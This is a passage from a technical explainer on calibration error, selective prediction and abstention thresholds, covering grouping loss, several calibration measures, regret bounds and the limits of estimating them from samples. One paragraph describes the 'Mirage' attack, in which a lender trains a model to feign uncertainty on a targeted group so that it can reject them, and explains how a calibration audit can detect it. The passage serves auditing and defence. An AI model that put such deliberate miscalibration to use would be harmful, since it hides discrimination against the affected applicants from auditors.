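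The paper also bounds the ranking error by the fraction of inputs that the model and the best ranking treat differently, but this fraction must be divided by 2c for the bound to hold. If a model accepts 10% of inputs and gets them all wrong, when it would have been right on a different 10%, the ranking error is 1 but the fraction treated differently is only 0.2. As with the bound t − ECE/c, the same errors lower accuracy more at low coverage because the model gives fewer answers.

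### Which methods narrowed the gap

The flaws in the theorem don't affect the measurements. Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of a hundred kinds of object, and compared four ways of getting a confidence. The baseline was the plain softmax, which temperature scaling corrected after training. Self-adaptive training relabels doubtful examples while the network learns. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports the same comparison. The gap in the table below is an average over all levels of coverage, so 0.086 means 8.6 percentage points of selective accuracy.

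| Network | Measure | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

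The evidence is clearest for the small network. Temperature scaling removed 94% of its calibration error but only about 1% of its gap. Self-adaptive training left the network badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.116, but gave it a smaller gap than temperature scaling did. The ensemble had more than twice the calibration error of the temperature-scaled network but a much smaller gap.

Temperature scaling keeps every label, so its failure to narrow the gap is direct evidence about ranking. The gains from the other two methods are harder to interpret because those methods also change the network's labels, and a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to rank wrongly. Rabanser and Papernot concede that methods applied during training affect ranking and overall accuracy together. Switching from the small network to ResNet-18, a better network, cut the gap from 0.086 to 0.033, a larger reduction than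 any of the scoring methods achieved.

The same pattern appeared in a short test on Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. The gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. The paper attributes this difference to label noise, but the questions were sorted by how well people and language models agreed on them, which probably reflects difficulty as well.

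### Can calibration make abstention worse?

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, concluded that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for spotting a model's mistakes. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one 50%. They compared ordinary training with five training methods known or expected to improve calibration. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 1, and mixup trains it on blends of two images.

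On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten kinds of object, all five methods lowered the average AUROC of all four networks tested. Label smoothing lowered it the most, cutting one network's AUROC from 90.8% to 81.9% and more than doubling the area under its risk-coverage curve. Focal loss, which puts more weight on hard examples, barely changed that network's AUROC, which fell to 90.7%. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered the same network's AUROC from 85.0% to 82.9%.

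The harm varied with the threshold. At a threshold low enough to accept 95% of correct predictions, the ordinary version of that network also accepted 45% of the wrong ones, and the version trained with mixup accepted 41%. Mixup was better by this measure on all four networks, despite its lower AUROC. At least part of the loss must therefore occur at stricter thresholds, which a cautious designer would choose.

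Galil and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, which examined 523 classifiers for ImageNet, an image collection with a thousand kinds of object. They fitted a temperature for each classifier on 5,000 images and tested it on another 45,000. The worst models improved a lot and came closer to the best ones. Models whose AUROC rose tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, but models whose ECE improved did not. A gain in one measure didn't imply a gain in the other. Galil and colleagues advised deciding task by task whether to use temperature scaling.

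The two groups changed different things, which explains most of their disagreement. The five methods in Zhu and colleagues' comparison produce a new network, which can rank inputs quite differently from the old one. The new ranking need not be better, even if the average gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller. Zhu and colleagues argue that the methods do harm because they bring average confidence into line with accuracy while making correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. Galil and colleagues kept each network and rescaled its scores with a temperature. This can reorder inputs because the temperature changes how much the rival labels affect each input's confidence. A thousand labels give many more rivals than ten, so there is probably more room for reorderings that help.

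Zhu and colleagues also report that temperature scaling doesn't improve the detection of mistakes, but Galil and colleagues saw an improvement in weak models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that swaps are extremely rare. The ranking argument explains why better calibration may not improve abstention, but it can't be used to predict whether a given method will help or harm. It would be simpler to choose the temperature by its effect on the risk-coverage curve, and then correct the resulting confidences with a strictly increasing function.

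Changing the order of inputs doesn't necessarily improve it, either. Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling fit separate adjustments for different labels and can reorder inputs freely. Rabanser recommends both methods for that reason in a thesis, but Rabanser and Papernot advise against them in their paper, citing 2024 experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which the methods consistently lowered the AUROC.

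### Inputs that share a confidence

No function of p can separate two inputs that have the same p. The earlier calibrated model reported 0.8 for every input, so p can't be used to rank its inputs. Suppose the model has a 99% chance of being right on each input in one half and a 61% chance on each input in the other. If it has to answer half of its inputs, it can do no better than choose them at random, which gives an expected accuracy of 80%.

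Researchers call the cost of this the grouping loss. If q is the true probability that the prediction is correct for one particular input, the average squared error of the confidence splits into three parts:

E[(Z − p)²] = E[(p − E[Z | p])²] + E[(q − E[Z | p])²] + E[q(1 − q)].

The terms on the right are the squared calibration error, the grouping loss and the irreducible noise. Calibration makes the first term zero but does not change the second. In the example, every q is 0.19 away from the average of 0.8, so the grouping loss is 0.19², or about 0.036.

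Nobody can observe q, so the grouping loss has to be estimated indirectly. One way is to split inputs with similar confidences by another known property, such as which scanner produced the x-ray, and compare the groups' accuracy. Any real difference proves that some grouping loss exists. If the groups don't differ, there may still be grouping loss that another split would reveal.

Rabanser and Papernot ran a test that works on this principle. They trained a small additional network to predict, from a classifier's internal features, whether the classifier was wrong, and checked how far its squared error fell below that of the classifier's own confidence. By the formula above, the most that such a network can gain is the calibration error plus the grouping loss. On CIFAR-100 the advantage grew substantially during training for both the plain softmax and the temperature-scaled version. Since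 temperature scaling had already reduced the calibration error, much of what remained was probably grouping loss. Self-adaptive training and the ensemble left the additional network little to gain. On photographs of 196 types of car, only the ensemble did. (The paper plots changes since the first round of training, so it shows how the advantage developed and not its full size.)

Calibration checks can still catch some ranking errors, including deliberate ones. Rabanser's thesis describes an attack called Mirage, in which a dishonest lender trains its model to be unsure about a chosen group of applicants while still predicting the correct label for them. The lender can then reject them on the grounds that the model abstained. An accuracy audit misses this, but a calibration audit can detect it because predictions with a confidence of, say, 0.4 turn out to be right nearly every time. The thesis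 proposes a cryptographic protocol that lets an auditor check the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level without seeing the model. The reference data must include people from the targeted group, and a high calibration error is a reason to investigate, not proof of intent.

Grouping loss limits this audit too. Suppose a fifth of the predictions with confidence 0.6 come from the targeted group and are always right, and the other four fifths are right half the time. Their average accuracy is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so they appear perfectly calibrated in the audit.

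### Selecting inputs whose confidences can be trusted

All the methods so far aim to accept the inputs that the model will get right. Fisch and colleagues proposed instead accepting the inputs on which the model's confidence is reliable. In their lung cancer example, the model should abstain when there is reason to doubt its 30% risk estimate, even if "no cancer" is probably correct. It may still output a label in such cases, but should withhold the confidence or flag it as doubtful.

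Their method leaves the original model fixed and trains a second network, the selector, to decide which predictions to release. Calibration error is hard to minimize directly, so the selector is trained to minimize a smoother substitute, while a constraint keeps coverage above a level the user sets. The researchers also altered the training data in many ways so that the selector would learn to recognize the conditions in which confidences are wrong. Across several image classification tasks and lung cancer risk assessment, the method lowered calibration error, averaged over levels of coverage, by 18 to 25% compared with standard rules such as accepting the most confident predictions.

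Selective recalibration trains the selector and adjusts the confidences at the same time. A correction with a single parameter, such as a temperature, often can't fit all the data. For example, if a model is overconfident on blurred images and underconfident on sharp ones, no single temperature is right for both. The selector can learn to reject most images of one kind, so that a single temperature fits what is left.

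Both approaches can lower accuracy. The selector in the last example might well reject the sharp images, which the model usually gets right, if that makes the remaining confidences easier to correct. In the earlier example of the older scanner, accuracy and calibration conflict even without recalibration. Rejecting that scanner's x-rays would raise accuracy from 95% to 97.8%, but every confidence would still be 0.95, so the calibration error would rise from zero to 0.028. A selector that minimizes only calibration error would therefore not reject them.

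A designer who needs accuracy can still use such a selector as a preliminary filter. If the confidences of the inputs that pass the filter are calibrated, the theorem about thresholds applies to them. Each input then has to pass both the filter and the threshold, so coverage is lower than with the filter alone. The accuracy guarantee also depends on how well the selector achieves calibration on new data.

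## Which measure of calibration error protects a thresholded decision?

The ECE and the cutoff calibration error both bound how far selective accuracy can fall below a threshold. Researchers have proposed many other measures, partly because the ECE can't be estimated reliably from a finite sample without extra assumptions. Some are easier to estimate, but they can be almost zero for a model whose answers above the threshold are all wrong. Rossellini and colleagues call a measure actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions, and testable if it can be estimated reliably from a finite sample. A designer needs both properties, because the guarantee is of little use unless someone can check that the value is small.

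### Six measures

E[Z | p] is the true accuracy at confidence p, "sup" means the largest value an expression can reach or approach, and "inf" means the smallest.

- Expected calibration error: ECE = E|E[Z | p] − p|.
- Maximum calibration error: sup over v of |E[Z | p = v] − v|, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any level the model uses.
- Cutoff calibration error: sup over intervals I of |E[(Z − p)·1{p in I}]|.
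- Smooth calibration error: sup over w of E[w(p)(Z − p)], where w(p) stays between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than p does.
- Distance from calibration: inf over g of E|g − p|, where g is any perfectly calibrated predictor that uses the same inputs.
- Calibration decision loss: sup over decision tasks of the average payoff a user would gain by acting on E[Z | p] instead of p. All payoffs are between 0 and 1.

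*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) introduces the calibration decision loss. In its example, a weather forecast gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, while the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because corrected forecasts would lead to the same decisions. Someone whose threshold is 30% does lose, because they carry an umbrella on the 40% days, when the true chance of rain is only 20%. The calibration decision loss is the loss in the worst task of this kind, and by Hu and Wu's formulas it is between 0.1 and 0.2 here.

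### One formula with different weights

Four of the six measures are the same expression,

sup over w of E[w(p)(Z − p)],

with different families of weights w. If w can be any function with values between −1 and 1, the best choice is 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, which gives the ECE. If w has to be 1 or −1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere, the result is the cutoff error. Weights that change gradually give the smooth error. The maximum calibration error needs weights that can exceed 1, as long as their average size does not, so that they can be concentrated on the worst confidence level.

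The overconfidence on accepted inputs is E[w(p)(Z − p)], where w(p) is −1 for p ≥ t and 0 for p < t. The weight families that define the ECE and the cutoff error contain this w, but the smooth family doesn't, because w jumps at t.

The distance from calibration is closely related to the smooth error, but it depends on which calibrated predictors are possible given the inputs, which can't be known from the pairs (p, Z) alone. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes it from the lower distance, the smallest distance possible under any set of inputs consistent with those pairs. The lower distance is always between half and twice the smooth error. Rossellini and colleagues treat the distance itself as something that can be determined from data, but Gopalan and colleagues cite a proof that no estimate based on the pairs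 can be accurate to better than a quadratic factor. For example, a true distance of 0.1 might be indistinguishable from one on the order of 0.01.

The calibration decision loss has a different form. Up to a factor of 2, it equals

sup over μ of E[(E[Z | p] − μ)₊·1{p ≤ μ} + (μ − E[Z | p])₊·1{p > μ}],

where x₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Here μ is a user's threshold. A gap counts only if the confidence and the true accuracy are on opposite sides of μ, and then only the part beyond μ counts.

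### A tiny change that ruins a threshold

Rossellini and colleagues use a small example to show why the distance from calibration isn't actionable. Let X be 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, and let the label equal X. A forecast of 0.75 for every input is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the forecast is instead 0.75 − ε when X is 1 and 0.75 + ε when X is 0. If we read the label as the correctness indicator Z, this describes a classifier that is slightly more confident when it is wrong.

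| X | Share of inputs | Z | Confidence | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 | 0.75 − ε | 0.25 + ε |
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0.75 + ε | 0.75 + ε |

The distance from calibration is at most ε, because moving every confidence by ε restores the calibrated forecast. The ECE rises from zero to 0.75 × (0.25 + ε) + 0.25 × (0.75 + ε) = 3/8 + ε. At a threshold of 0.75, the original classifier answers every input and is right 75% of the time. The altered classifier answers only the quarter of inputs that it gets wrong, so its selective accuracy is zero, however small ε is.

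Chow's costs lead to the same conclusion. If a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.25, the altered classifier's average cost is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375. Answering below 0.75 and abstaining above it would cost 0.0625, so the regret is 3/8.

Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran used a similar example in 2023 to argue for the distance from calibration. They considered it a defect that the ECE changes so much when the forecasts barely move. For someone who applies a threshold, though, this jump is appropriate, because the decisions change just as abruptly. Any measure that is zero for calibrated forecasts and varies continuously with the forecasts must be close to zero here when ε is small, so it cannot protect a user who applies an exact threshold.

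The example requires the threshold to fall in a gap of width 2ε between two confidence levels. At a threshold of 0.7, the altered classifier still answers everything and is right 75% of the time. This kind of failure probably rarely happens by accident, but a small distance from calibration doesn't rule it out.

### How the measures compare

Rossellini and colleagues prove that

distance² / 9 ≤ cutoff error ≤ ECE.

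The second inequality is familiar from the accuracy bounds. The proof of the first divides the confidences into N ranges of equal width and replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its range, so the new confidences are calibrated. The average change in confidence is at most N times the cutoff error, plus 1/N for the width of a range. Choosing N close to 1/√(cutoff error) keeps this below 3√(cutoff error).

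The square in the bound is necessary because the cutoff error can shrink as fast as the square of the distance from calibration. Suppose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and divided into N equal ranges, and the true accuracy throughout each range equals its midpoint. The cutoff error is then 1/(8N²), while the distance from calibration is proportional to 1/N.

A small distance does limit the ECE if the model's confidence levels are well separated. If every two levels differ by at least b, the ECE is at most (1 + 1/b) times the distance. For confidences in steps of 0.1, the factor is 11. In the 0.75 example, b is only 2ε, so the factor is 1 + 1/(2ε), which is very large when ε is small.

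### Regret and the accuracy of accepted answers

Suppose a user answers when the confidence p passes a threshold. A remapping h replaces each p with another number h(p) before the comparison, and the regret is the average loss that the best remapping would have avoided. By the earlier bounds, the regret is at most the ECE if any remapping is allowed, and at most twice the cutoff error if only monotone remappings are allowed. Monotone remappings can be decreasing, and the 0.75 example shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. The cutoff error there is 3/16 + 3ε/4, and the best remapping, which reverses the order of the confidences, reduces the average loss by 3/8. If only increasing remappings are allowed, the regret is at most the cutoff error, because an increasing remapping only moves the threshold, which changes the decision on a single interval of confidence.

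Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that it is arbitrary and leaves out other kinds of miscalibration, such as systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. That is a poor example, because Hu and Wu's forecasts of 40% and 60% are underconfident, yet an increasing remapping corrects them and their cutoff error is 0.1. A better example is a model that is unreliable in one middle band of confidence and reliable on both sides of it, which the restriction does leave out.

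Both groups also ran simulations in which a logistic regression was fitted to 500 points and the true probability of the outcome mixed a straight line with a U-shaped curve. Rossellini and colleagues found that regret was small when the ECE or the cutoff error was small, while the distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with regret. When Bairaktari and colleagues repeated the test with every forecast f replaced by 1 − f, the cutoff error no longer correlated with regret. A more likely explanation than theirs is that the cutoff error is only an upper limit on one kind of regret, so the actual regret can be far below it. They attribute the result to the best remapping no longer being monotone, but the reversal only exchanges increasing and decreasing remappings, and the limit of twice the cutoff error covers both.

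For the accuracy of accepted answers, we already have the lower bounds t − cutoff error/c, t − ECE/c and, for a uniform gap, t minus the maximum calibration error. The calibration decision loss gives another. Consider a task in which a correct answer pays 1, a wrong answer pays 0 and abstaining pays t. A user who trusts the confidences answers when p ≥ t. Abstaining on all those inputs instead would change the average payoff by E[(t − Z)·1{p ≥ t}], which can't exceed the calibration decision loss. Dividing by the coverage gives

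selective accuracy ≥ t − calibration decision loss / c.

Neither the decision-loss bound nor the cutoff bound is always better. Suppose a model's confidences are spread evenly from 0.02 to 1 and always exceed its accuracy by 0.02. The ECE and the cutoff error are both 0.02, but the calibration decision loss is only about 0.0004, because few inputs have their confidence and accuracy on opposite sides of any given threshold. At a threshold of t = 0.95, coverage is about 5%. The cutoff bound guarantees 56% accuracy and the decision-loss bound guarantees 94%, while the actual accuracy is 95.5%.

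The order reverses when the errors alternate in sign. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes a forecast spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, where the true frequency is alternately 0.2 above and 0.2 below the forecast, in 25 cycles. The ECE is 0.2 and the calibration decision loss is at least 0.04, but the cutoff error is only 0.004 because neighbouring errors cancel in any wide interval. At a threshold of 0.7, a sixth of the inputs pass. The lower bound on their average true frequency is 0.7 − 0.004 × 6 = 67.6% using the cutoff error and below zero using the ECE.

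### Why no measure can protect every user

Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss is between ECE² and 2 × ECE. This loss has the broadest guarantee of the six measures, but it isn't testable. Bairaktari and colleagues show that no measure can be testable if it protects everyone who treats the forecasts as exact probabilities.

The proof starts from a perfectly calibrated forecast p, spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The user reports a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a payoff of 1 − (a − Z)², where Z is the outcome, either 0 or 1. Someone who trusts the forecast does best to report a = p. We then treat a sample of any size as a complete population. Its values of p are all different, so a remapping can send each one to the outcome that followed it, which would have given the user a perfect payoff. The regret from reporting p is therefore the average of (p − Z)², which is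 at least 1/9 because p is never within 1/3 of the outcome.

An actionable measure must be at least as large as the regret in every population, including this one, so its value on the sample is at least 1/9. A testable measure's value on the sample must approach its true value, zero, as the sample grows, so no measure can be both actionable and testable.

Bairaktari and colleagues use a strict definition of testability, in which the measure computed on the sample must be close to its true value. Rossellini and colleagues allow any estimator. The two definitions give the same error rates for the measures Bairaktari and colleagues discuss.

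The proof relies on a user who has a continuum of possible reports and can reconsider each one separately. A user who only answers or abstains, and can reconsider each action only as a whole, is much better protected. If abstaining has payoff t, switching all answers to abstentions, or all abstentions to answers, gains at most the cutoff error. A testable measure therefore protects a single threshold. The impossibility matters mainly when the same forecasts serve users with many actions, because the known bound on the gain in terms of the cutoff error grows with the number of actions.

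### Rounding before deciding

Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the impossibility by changing how the user responds to a forecast. The user first rounds it to a grid and then treats the rounded value as a true probability. Many forecasts now share a grid point, so hindsight can no longer match each one to its own outcome. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, uses the same rounding:

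1. Choose a grid with steps of 1/m and round each confidence to one of its two neighbouring grid points at random, with probabilities that keep the average at p. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a confidence of 0.73 becomes 0.7 with probability 70% and 0.8 with probability 30%.
2. For each grid point j/m, let π_j be the share of inputs that land there and q_j their accuracy.
3. Compute the loss L_m = max over i of [Σ_{j≤i} π_j(q_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j>i} π_j(i/m − q_j)₊]. This is close to the earlier formula for the calibration decision loss, but it ignores gaps small enough to come from the rounding.
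4. Choose m among 2, 4, 8 and so on to make the larger of L_m and 1/m as small as possible. That larger number is the measure.

A finer grid lowers the rounding error 1/m but never lowers L_m when the number of steps doubles, so the last step balances the two. A user who rounds with the chosen m has a regret of at most 2 × measure + 2/m in every task with payoffs between 0 and 1, against every way of replacing one action with another. The same reasoning as for the calibration decision loss gives

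selective accuracy ≥ t − (2 × measure + 2/m)/c,

where c is now the coverage after rounding.

In the 0.75 example with ε = 0.001, the best grid has m = 64, and the measure is about 0.024. Both confidences, 0.749 and 0.751, round to 0.75 with probability 93.6%. At a threshold of 0.75, the classifier now answers 95.2% of inputs and is right on 73.7% of them, instead of none. The guarantee is 66.7%.

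With random rounding, the same x-ray might get an answer one day and go to a radiologist the next, which a hospital may not accept. Bairaktari and colleagues note that always rounding down preserves the decision guarantee and the testability but makes the measure discontinuous. In the example, rounding down would keep 0.749 and 0.751 apart on every grid with at least four steps. The measure would be about 0.31, so the user would at least have a warning.

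Rounding is an old idea, and twice the ECE of rounded forecasts also bounds regret. But the cutoff error has a smaller sampling error, which for T examples shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of T^(−1/3). Bairaktari and colleagues also considered making the cutoff error fully actionable by raising it to a power. They prove that the exponent can be at most 2/3, which slows the rate to T^(−1/3) at best. ChatGPT Pro found the proof, and they checked it.

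### Adding noise

Users can also add noise to each forecast before deciding. Gopalan and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Hartline, Wu and Yang in which the noise is a random number between −σ and σ. The average loss then exceeds that of any calibrated forecast for the same problem by at most a constant times (σ + W/σ), where W measures how far apart the two forecasts are. If σ is the square root of the smooth calibration error, the bound on the excess over the nearest calibrated forecast is of the same order as σ.

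For a selective classifier, the noise has the same effect as a random threshold between t − σ and t + σ. The probability of answering rises gradually across this range, with a slope of 1/(2σ), so it becomes one of the weights that the smooth error allows if we multiply it by 2σ. No answered input has a confidence below t − σ. Together these facts give

selective accuracy ≥ t − σ − smooth error/(2σc), for σ up to 1/2.

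In the 0.75 example with ε = 0.001, the smooth error is about 0.0009, so σ should be about 0.03. The classifier then answers 49% of inputs and is right on 73.7% of them, where the bound guarantees at least 69%.

The guarantee weakens at low coverage. With a smooth error of 0.0001 and a coverage of 5%, the best σ is about 0.03, and accuracy could still fall by as much as 6 points.

More elaborate ways of responding to the forecast can't remove the square root from the regret. Bairaktari and colleagues prove this with two populations that have the same small smooth error s. In one, the forecast is 1/2 − √s or 1/2 + √s at random, and the outcome is a fair coin toss. In the other, the forecast is always 1/2 − √s and is almost exactly right. A user who sees 1/2 − √s can't tell which population it comes from, and for some payoffs the best action differs between the two. Whatever the user does,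 their regret is on the order of √s in one of the populations. A smooth error of 0.0001 can therefore mean a regret on the order of 0.01.

Gopalan and colleagues extend the guarantee to uncalibrated benchmarks, as long as noise is added to the benchmark too. The user may then remap the noisy benchmark in any way.

### Comparing neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber proposed rankECE in September 2026 as a substitute for the squared version of the ECE, E[(E[Z | p] − p)²]. The difficulty with the squared version is that Z − p for a single input is mostly noise, and squaring the noise makes it add up. If we had two independent outcomes Z and Z′ at the same confidence, the average of (Z − p)(Z′ − p) would be exactly the squared gap, because independent noise cancels in the product. Real confidences rarely coincide, so Chatterjee and Barber sort the n inputs by confidence and multiply the gaps of neighbours:

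estimate = (1/n) Σ (Z_i − p_i)(Z_{i+1} − p_{i+1}).

rankECE is the expected value of this estimate for samples of size n. If n is at least 4, it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. It never exceeds the squared ECE and is lower by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap E[Z | p] − p rises and falls as p goes from 0 to 1. In the example with 25 alternating cycles, the squared ECE is 0.04, and with 10,000 inputs rankECE is at least 0.0379. A squared ECE computed from ten bins is at most 0.016, because errors cancel inside each bin. rankECE also fails to detect the gap if it alternates much faster than the sample can resolve.

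Its decision guarantee also restricts the remappings. For a remapping that consists of M monotone pieces, the regret is at most

√(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n).

With M = 1 and 10,000 inputs, this is 0.04 even if rankECE is zero. Reducing it to 0.01 would take at least 160,000 inputs.

Chatterjee and Barber's comparison with binning also leads to a bound on selective accuracy. Their theorem says that rankECE is at least the squared ECE computed from K bins, minus 4K/n. If we use two bins, one below t and one from t upward, then

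selective accuracy ≥ t − √((rankECE + 8/n)/c).

In the earlier hospital example, the model was overconfident by 0.4 on 5% of its x-rays, so the squared ECE is 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.008. For a very large sample, the bound is 0.95 − √(0.008/0.05) = 55%, which is the true accuracy on those x-rays. With n = 10,000 and rankECE close to 0.008, the bound is about 53%.

The cutoff error is the simplest choice for a single threshold because it is testable and needs no rounding or noise. The soft-binned loss is worth the extra trouble when many users with different tasks share the same confidences. In the table, "testable" means testable without assumptions about the data, and c is the coverage of the user's rule.

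| Measure | What it guarantees | Can it be estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Accuracy ≥ t − ECE/c; regret ≤ ECE against every remapping | Only if the model uses few distinct confidences |
| Maximum calibration error | Accuracy ≥ t − maximum error | Only if the model uses few distinct confidences |
| Cutoff calibration error | Accuracy ≥ t − cutoff error/c; regret ≤ 2 × cutoff error against monotone remappings | Testable |
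| Distance from calibration | Nothing for an exact threshold | Only roughly; the lower distance is testable |
| Smooth calibration error | Nothing for an exact threshold; with noise, accuracy ≥ t − σ − smooth error/(2σc) | Testable |
| Calibration decision loss | Accuracy ≥ t − loss/c; regret ≤ loss in every task with payoffs from 0 to 1 | Only if the model uses few distinct confidences |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | After rounding, accuracy ≥ t − (2 × loss + 2/m)/c; regret ≤ 2 × loss + 2/m in every such task | Testable |
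| rankECE | Accuracy ≥ t − √((rankECE + 8/n)/c); regret ≤ √(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n) against remappings with M monotone pieces | Testable |

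## Can calibration error be measured from a finite sample?

The bounds so far assume that the calibration error is known, but a hospital has to estimate it from labelled x-rays. The ECE is usually estimated by sorting the test inputs into bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these differences, with each bin weighted by its share of the inputs. For the ten invented predictions in the first table, this gives 0.132 with a single bin and 0.308 with one bin per prediction. The true ECE could be lower or higher than both figures.

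### Too few bins and too many

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model's confidences are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, and it is right whenever its confidence is below 0.5 and wrong whenever it is above. A bin from 0.45 to 0.55 has a mean confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50%, so the estimated ECE is zero. The true ECE is about 0.5, and if the model answers only when its confidence is above 0.5, all its answers are wrong.

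Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of bins and any model whose output is a continuous, one-to-one function of its input, the binned error can be 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. They choose the data so that all confidences lie close to 0.5. If a bin's mean confidence is v, they make the outcome "yes" for the fraction v of the bin with the lowest confidences and "no" for the rest. Each bin's mean confidence then matches its frequency of "yes", although every confidence is wrong by almost 0.5.

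With unlimited data, the binned calibration error never exceeds the true error, and splitting a bin never lowers the binned error. To see how much published figures might understate the error, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 other images. They used the square root of the average squared gap instead of the ECE. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. The ECE also rose with the number of bins on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the error bars were too wide to tell whether it did.

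The binned ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that outputs slightly less than 1/2 when the answer is "no" and slightly more when it is "yes". With an odd number of equal-width bins, both outputs fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. With an even number, a boundary at 1/2 separates them and the binned ECE is almost 1/2.

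Narrow bins can make the estimated ECE too high. A bin with few inputs rarely has an observed accuracy equal to its true accuracy, and these errors don't cancel because ECE averages absolute differences. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidences all close to 0.8, and 1,000 test inputs are split evenly among 15 bins. With about 67 inputs in each bin, the observed accuracy is typically off by about 4 percentage points, so the estimated ECE is around 0.04 even though the true value is zero. With 100 bins, the estimate is around 0.10.

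This noise could also explain part of the rise on ImageNet if the estimate isn't corrected for it. By a rough calculation, though, it would take about 200 bins for noise alone to double an error of 0.02 on 25,000 images.

### Subtracting the noise

The noise is easier to remove from the squared error. Suppose a model outputs only B different confidences. For one of them, s, let n_s be the number of test inputs that receive it, q their true accuracy and ŷ their observed accuracy. The expected value of (s − ŷ)² is

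(s − q)² + q(1 − q)/n_s,

where the second term is pure noise. A correction that Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology subtracts an estimate of this term:

estimate = Σ (n_s/n) · [(s − ŷ)² − ŷ(1 − ŷ)/(n_s − 1)].

If n_s is at least 2, the subtracted term has expected value exactly q(1 − q)/n_s. The estimate for a perfectly calibrated model is therefore zero on average, though individual estimates can be negative.

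Without the correction, each confidence level adds a bias of up to 1/(4n), so the total bias from B levels is on the order of B/n. Making this small compared with the squared error E² takes on the order of B/E² test inputs. The correction removes the bias and leaves only random errors, of order 1/n at each level. These can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel and add up to only about √B/n. The number of inputs needed falls to the order of √B/E². For E = 0.02 and B = 100, that is 25,000 instead of 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

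Kumar and colleagues tested both estimators on CIFAR-10 by drawing repeated samples from 7,000 images and comparing the estimates with the calibration error on all 7,000. The corrected estimate was much closer to that error, especially for small samples or many confidence levels. They also proposed a correction for the ECE itself, which worked well in experiments but without a proof that it works in general. Neither correction can detect miscalibration that cancels inside a bin. If a model outputs a continuous range of confidences, the corrected estimate applies only to its binned version.

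### Why no procedure can guarantee a low ECE for every distribution

Rossellini and colleagues prove that the difficulty isn't specific to binning. Consider any procedure that takes n labelled examples and returns a predictor f_n. It might train a neural network on half of them and recalibrate it on the rest. Two definitions are needed:

- S_γ is the smallest number of distinct output values that covers at least a fraction 1 − γ of inputs.
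- V_γ is the smallest value of E[Var(Y | X)·1{X in A}] over all sets A that contain at least a fraction γ of inputs. Here X is the input and Y the outcome, so V_γ measures how unpredictable the outcomes are.

Suppose the procedure guarantees P(ECE(f_n) ≤ a) ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution of the data. Then, for every distribution,

P(S_γ ≤ n²) ≥ 1 − 2e(a + δ + 1/n)/V_γ, where e ≈ 2.718.

If a and δ are small and the outcomes are noisy, the predictor's values on most inputs must come from a set of at most n² numbers. A procedure that returns a smooth, strictly increasing function of a continuous score therefore can't have such a guarantee.

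The argument treats a sample of n² examples as a complete population, as in the earlier proof that no testable measure protects every user. This population's ECE is large if confidences hardly ever repeat, but the procedure receives only n of the examples and can't distinguish this population from the original one.

The theorem also rules out a general test for low ECE. With such a test, an engineer could train a network on half of the data, test it on the other half, and use a constant prediction instead if the network failed. This procedure would guarantee a low ECE and still often return a continuous predictor.

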